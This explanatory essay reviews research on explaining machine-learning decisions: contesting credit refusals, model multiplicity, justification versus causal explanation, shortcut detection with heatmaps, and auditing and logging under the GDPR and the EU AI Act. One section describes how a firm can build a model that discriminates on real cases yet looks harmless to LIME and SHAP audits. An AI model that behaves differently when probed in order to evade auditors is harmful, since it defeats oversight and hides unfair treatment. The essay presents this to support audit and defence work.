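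Suppose the lender's data about Ana contains two errors. One of her two missed payments belongs to another customer with the same name, and her debt is recorded as 12 although she has since paid it down to 9. If she proves the first error and the lender corrects it, the model still rejects her application because of her income and debt. With both corrections, the model approves it. If the lender's letter had mentioned only the missed payments, she might have had that error corrected and then given up without checking the debt. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see all the data the lender used about them, and to be able to try a limited number of other values on the model.

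**Conflicting models.** The same data and methods can produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, a situation that researchers call predictive multiplicity. The differences may come from arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose the lender's tree came from past data, and the lender trains 20 more in the same way. Fourteen refuse Ana. The other six approve her, because they put the cut-offs at three missed payments and a debt of 13. Whichever answer is correct, at least six of the 20 trees are wrong about her. In general,

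chance that a model trained this way is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

which here is 30%. The proof assumes that the data about her are correct and that the lender's model is in effect a random draw from those it might have trained.

This figure is the chance that the training process would produce a model that misjudges Ana, not the chance that this particular refusal was a mistake. The 14 trees that refuse her are either all correct or all wrong. Even if all the trees agreed, they could still be wrong because of a shared fault in the data. So a 14–6 split seems a better reason to have a person review her case than to approve it automatically. The split also shows her that an arbitrary choice in training may have decided the outcome, which nobody could learn by explaining only the model that refused her.

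An applicant can also challenge a decision with evidence the model didn't use. Suppose Ana missed payments because she lost her job last year. If she has now signed a contract for a better job, she can argue that her record no longer predicts much, even though every entry on the form was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that optimal predictions based on more evidence make no more mistakes on average, and may make fewer. But the lender probably has no model that includes employment contracts, so Ana has to persuade a member of staff. The proof also applies only if the lender considers the same kind of evidence for everyone, whereas applicants will volunteer only what helps them. A lender should allow for that, but it isn't a good reason to ignore the contract.

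Explanation methods are less limited than the paper's title suggests. Trying corrected values on the model is a counterfactual test, so evidence of wrong data depends on the kind of causal explanation these methods aim to supply. Freiesleben and colleagues also set ethical objections aside. If changing only an applicant's race would reverse the decision, that is direct evidence that the lender treated them unfairly, and the applicant doesn't need to show that they would have repaid the loan.

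Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. For example, the right to express a view would cover submitting new evidence, and the right to an explanation would cover trying other values and learning how far similar models disagree. The Court of Justice has not confirmed this reading. The proposal would also cost lenders money, since they would have to train extra models, answer queries without exposing trade secrets and read what applicants send. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that perhaps lenders that can't support a real challenge to their decisions should not automate them.

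### Are people owed reasons or causes?

Some writers think that the search for causes has led the law in the wrong direction. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, start from the philosophical distinction between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, and a normative reason is what makes an act right. In their example, John fears that he has a disease carried in the blood, and he donates blood because the service will test it and tell him if he has the disease, which is less trouble than seeing his doctor. That explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have gone to a doctor without putting anyone at risk. Their argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

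1. Someone who loses out from a decision needs to know whether it was right.
2. What caused the decision does not settle that. Only normative reasons do.
3. Methods such as LIME and SHAP promise to reveal what moved the model, but with complex models they usually fail.
4. People can give normative reasons for a decision without knowing what happened inside the model.
5. So the people affected should have a right to a justification, not to an explanation.

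They compare this to a court of appeal, which examines the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion without trying to reconstruct the judge's thinking. If a patient asks why he is low in the queue for a kidney, a hospital should be able to discuss his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the claims of other patients, and to assure him that race played no part. A system that moved people down the queue for driving a red sports car would not deserve trust, even if it were perfectly transparent.

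Górski similarly concludes that a bank that buys in a credit score should give its own reasons for its decision, just as a Polish court that relies on an expert can't justify its ruling just by saying that the expert had decided. Those reasons needn't describe the mechanism, since nobody expects a judge to describe which of their neurons fired. Górski also reports that lawyers who saw the output of tools such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM were unsure what to make of it.

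Explaining what caused a decision is not enough to justify it. A lender could fully explain what led it to refuse Ana a loan without saying why two missed payments should count against someone who has just lost a job. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to show that such people default more often and that it is fair to apply this pattern to her. Ana could then dispute either claim.

People who write a justification after a decision can choose a reason that had nothing to do with it. Suppose two loan applicants have the same income, debt and payment record, but a lender's model approves one and refuses the other because of a postcode. Staff then write to the refused applicant, "Your debt is high for your income." This is true and would be a respectable reason to refuse a loan, so a reviewer who saw only the letter would uphold the decision. Someone could find the real cause only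 by changing the postcode and running the model again, or by comparing the two applicants' files.

Babic and colleagues accept that organisations can produce false justifications, and that some use them merely to placate people, but argue that a stated reason at least commits the organisation to something others can examine. They also want people to examine the pattern of outcomes. They think a hospital would find it hard to justify putting 50 older, sicker white patients ahead of 50 younger, healthier black patients. A regulator could catch the postcode lender in the same way, but a refused applicant couldn't, because they have no access to other applicants' files.

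In a footnote, they make an exception to the comparison with courts. A court of appeal would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. The bribe matters because it helped cause the judgment, however well the judge argued it. Reliance on a postcode may disqualify a refusal in the same way. The person affected therefore needs some assurance that the stated reason was a good one and that the decision depended on it.

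The risk grows if software writes the justifications. Górski suggests that language models could do this, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate, while Babic and colleagues think that moral reasoning should stay with people. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) gives a reason to side with Babic and colleagues. It argues that the law makes officials give reasons partly because this puts social pressure on them to decide well, which doesn't work on a machine. In the paper's view, a machine's explanations can then only make people accept the system's authority, which an organisation can abuse. The paper is about explanation tools, but a fluent justification from a language model would have the same effect.

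*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) found broad agreement that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable, but said the Court of Justice would have to settle how far it requires explanations. The Court's answer in CK's case refers to the procedure and principles "actually applied". A company does not meet that requirement by sending her a good reason that it never used.

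## Explanations for developers and auditors

Developers and auditors, unlike a refused applicant, can often test an explanation by running the model themselves. Developers have to find and fix faults, so they can judge an explanation by whether the repair it suggests works. Auditors have to check a firm's claims about its own system, and the firm may not want them to find problems.

### Shortcuts that heatmaps exposed

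A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that happens to go with the right answer in its training data. The best-known example comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very accurate. For some horse pictures, the network's heatmap covered the horse and rider, while the older model's was centred on the bottom left-hand corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag.

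The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the older model's decision but hardly affected the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the organisers and entrants of an image-recognition competition had not noticed the tags for many years.

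Once the interventions had confirmed the fault, the obvious repair was to remove the tags and retrain the model. The heatmap was easy to interpret because anyone can see that a tag isn't part of a horse.

The network had a shortcut too, but the researchers missed it when they looked through its heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object. They found it later with software that sorts heatmaps into groups, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the network was relying on the padding added at the borders to make the pictures square. This padding was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. When the researchers padded the pictures differently, the network's output changed considerably.

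### Faults that the developer does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, using each shortcut only on images with one particular answer. For example, they put the tag on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They classed a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images produced that answer more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it produced that answer less than 10% of the time.

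They then measured how similar various saliency maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Plain gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on a tagged X-ray, and a map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on a tagged X-ray, and a map that highlights only the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |
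| Faulty model and normal model, both on an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.75 |

When a developer checks a tagged X-ray, the saliency map will probably highlight the tag, but it highlights the tag almost as strongly when the model ignores it. If the developer has only untagged X-rays, as in the last row, Guided Backpropagation produces a map for the faulty model that looks much like the normal model's. Plain gradients produce different maps for the two models, but a developer usually has no normal model to compare against, so can't tell that the faulty model's map is unusual. All the saliency methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

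Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the faulty classifier, the median answers were:

| What people saw | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 |
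| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty classifier. But an answer of 3 is not a rejection, and people who saw the training images also gave the normal classifier a 3. The only group that rejected the faulty classifier received scores for named concepts and a warning about shortcuts. These scores measure how much the output depends on a concept someone chose in advance, such as stripes, so they can't reveal dependence on a concept nobody thought to test.

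*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare kinds of explanation on this task. The two papers may not conflict much in practice, because software can detect differences that people overlook, as it did with the padding.

### Do odd heatmaps warn of errors?

Developers could also monitor a model after its release by treating a strange heatmap as a sign of a wrong prediction. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tried this with two networks trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested each network on 303,768 decisions from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the abnormalities the networks reported were false alarms, so a good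 warning signal would have been useful.

The researchers scored each heatmap by how concentrated it was on the chest. Adding this score to an error detector based on the network's confidence never improved the detector by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Hanoi, 57% of one network's reported findings were false alarms, compared with 42% of the half with the highest confidence and 50% of the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps. At the original hospital, selecting findings by heatmap slightly increased the proportion of false alarms. The heatmaps had passed a randomisation test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned.

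A radiologist might notice things in a heatmap that this simple score leaves out. But some faults don't concern which parts of an image a network uses. At Stanford, one network's detection rate for oedema, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, fell from 42% to under 1%, although the network still ranked the patients well. The cut-off that suited the first hospital was wrong for the second. The right response is to reset the cut-off, but a heatmap wouldn't show that this was needed.

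### Explanations built into the model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to make explanations more useful for fixing a model by changing how they train it. Their language model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of named concepts, drawn from a library of over 33,000, and a separate channel for whatever the concepts don't cover. The score for each possible output is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and this channel. A developer can see which concepts contributed to an unwanted output, look up similar training text, and reduce a concept's influence without retraining the model. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

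This design lets a developer test the explanation and the repair together by turning the concept down and checking whether the fault disappears. However, an exact sum doesn't guarantee that a concept's name describes it correctly, and some of the fault may come from the unnamed channel.

### Traces after a failure

In systems of several AI agents, the fault may be in what one agent passed to another. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built such systems. One said that developers usually start to think about transparency "when things don't go as expected", and for those cases wanted an audit log showing what information the agents had fetched, why they had chosen each tool and how they had interacted. Another wanted to see what each agent knew at every moment, because an agent could take in bad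 information.

The catch-22 in the title is that organisations need transparency before they can rely on a system for long, but at first they mostly want proof that it works. Some participants wanted transparency from the start, for example through open code. A sample of thirteen people from one company can't show how common these attitudes are. But logging has to be in place before a failure happens in order to record it.

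Even with a full log, the developer still has to work out which message caused the failure. They can change a message and rerun the agents from that point, much as activation patching does inside a network. This may take many reruns, since agents can behave differently each time.

### When a firm wants the explanation to mislead

Explanations can mislead developers by accident, but auditors also have to allow for deliberate deception. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers a firm that wants to use a discriminatory model but must first let regulators query it. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real case. The paper showed that the firm could build a model that discriminates against real people but gives harmless results on the artificial copies, so that the resulting scores describe the harmless behaviour.

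They tested this on data about American defendants, American communities and German loan applicants, with models that decided purely by race or, for the loans, by gender. In the simplest version, the deception removed race or gender from the top of LIME's ranking in at least 91% of test cases in every dataset, and from the top of SHAP's in at least 84%. In a more complicated version, it worked less often against SHAP, but still in about two thirds of cases.

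*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence, but a defence against one known trick gives little assurance against others. Auditors can also make it harder for the firm to fool them by not announcing which method they will use, since Slack and colleagues found that models designed to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP.

Records of real decisions are better evidence, because a discriminatory model has to discriminate in those decisions to serve its purpose. An auditor can compare applicants who have similar finances but different postcodes. This requires enough similar applicants, and the auditor has to consider whether another difference explains the result. The firm could also falsify or omit records, so the auditor should check a sample against documents that others hold, such as refusal letters and bank statements. The Vienna court's expert likewise wanted other people's scores so that CK could test the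 company's formula. Auditors can use a firm's explanation to decide what to test, but not as a substitute for testing.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even an honest firm may be able to offer conflicting explanations, because equally accurate models can make the same decision for different reasons. This is called explanatory multiplicity. Suppose that every past applicant with two or more missed payments also had an overdraft, and nobody else did. A lender could train either of these models on the data:

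| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Missed payments | Overdraft |
| Accuracy on past applicants | The same as B | The same as A |
| Applicant with both problems | Refuse | Refuse |
| Reason for that refusal | Two missed payments | An overdraft |
| Applicant with only an overdraft | Approve | Refuse |

Both models refuse, and each explanation of the refusal is faithful to its own model. This differs from predictive multiplicity, where models disagree about the decision, and from the XOR networks, where researchers found many explanations of one network.

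The two horse classifiers are a real example, and the chest X-ray networks may be another. The X-ray networks had almost equal overall scores for distinguishing patients with a condition from those without it (0.847 and 0.837), but on a set of Stanford X-rays the brightest point of the heatmap was inside the radiologists' outline 58% of the time for one network and 38% for the other. Chapagai and colleagues found that Grad-CAM explains the second type of network poorly, so part of the gap may come from the method. When explanations conflict, an auditor has to intervene on the inputs to find out whether the models really differ.

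Multiplicity lets a developer choose the model with the better reasons, ideally after testing both on people who have an overdraft but no missed payments. It also creates a risk for an auditor, because a lender could decide with model B and explain the decision with model A, and the explanation would fit every past decision. The auditor therefore needs a reliable record of which model the lender used for each decision.

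### What the AI Act requires firms to record

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and check how it operates in the organisations that use it. Article 13 requires the system's maker to design it so that those organisations can interpret its output, and to give them instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

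Neither article applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as some medical devices. Firms that follow official technical standards can presume that they comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had come out.

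Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so Ana's lender would have to decide for itself which events are relevant. It could record every application and result and still leave out what an auditor needs to rerun a decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what. For example, a log may show that a loan officer confirmed a refusal but not whether the officer opened the bank statements.

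The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, although other laws may require longer. A lender that kept its logs for only six months could not have corrected its refusals when it learned two years later that its data supplier had miscounted missed payments.

### A duty to explain without the records

The lender that owes Ana an explanation may have bought its model from another firm, which may in turn rent a language model from a third. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, points out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. Businesses that connect to an outside AI service often log what goes in and what comes out, but not the steps between. The missing items matter in different ways:

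| Missing from the lender's log | What an auditor can't find out |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the model under examination is the one that refused Ana |
| Cut-offs | Whether the same score would have got her the loan a month earlier |
| Instructions to a language model | Whether someone told it to be stricter with some applicants |
| Documents the system retrieved | Whether it read another customer's file |

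Providers also update the models they host, so a later test may examine a different system. The lender can't recreate these records when Ana complains, so before it makes any decisions, it needs contracts that give it the records and the right to rerun old cases or have the provider do so. A small lender may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI company, but it could instead use a simpler model that it can store and run itself.

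### Purpose-specific tests before new methods

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, producing methods before deciding what they are for or how to tell whether they work. They want researchers to prioritize clear definitions, the properties an explanation needs for its purpose, tests with real tasks and users, and ways of acting on the results. They don't call for a pause on new methods, and their criticism isn't aimed at research into model internals for its own sake.

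Researchers used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It labeled 77% as proposing a new method, 11% as formally defining what the explanation should achieve, and 11% as including a study with users. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap between new methods and the other two categories is too large to be a classification error.

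They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, yet 26 said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and some may have been mistaken about the benefit, as participants in many user studies were.

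One objection is that quick experiments with new methods help practitioners now, while developing foundations could take years. Another is that deep learning also advanced by trial and error, with theory coming later. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became measurably more accurate, whereas explanation research has no comparable measure of progress.

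That reply is convincing, but it is a stronger argument for better tests than for settling definitions first. Deep learning had shared benchmarks long before anyone agreed on why it worked. Adebayo and colleagues planted a shortcut and asked people whether they would release the model, and they didn't need a general definition of explanation to do so. Moshkovitz and colleagues might accept this, since the definitions they want are tied to particular purposes.

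They also suggest testing methods more cheaply with automatic scores, once studies with people have shown that the scores predict success at a given task. For debugging, researchers could plant faults in models and count how many developers find and repair them with each method. A faithfulness score would be worth using if the methods that scored higher also led to more repairs. Only three of the 34 people surveyed mentioned regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey offers little guidance on auditing. Tests for auditors would have to include models whose makers are trying to deceive the auditors.
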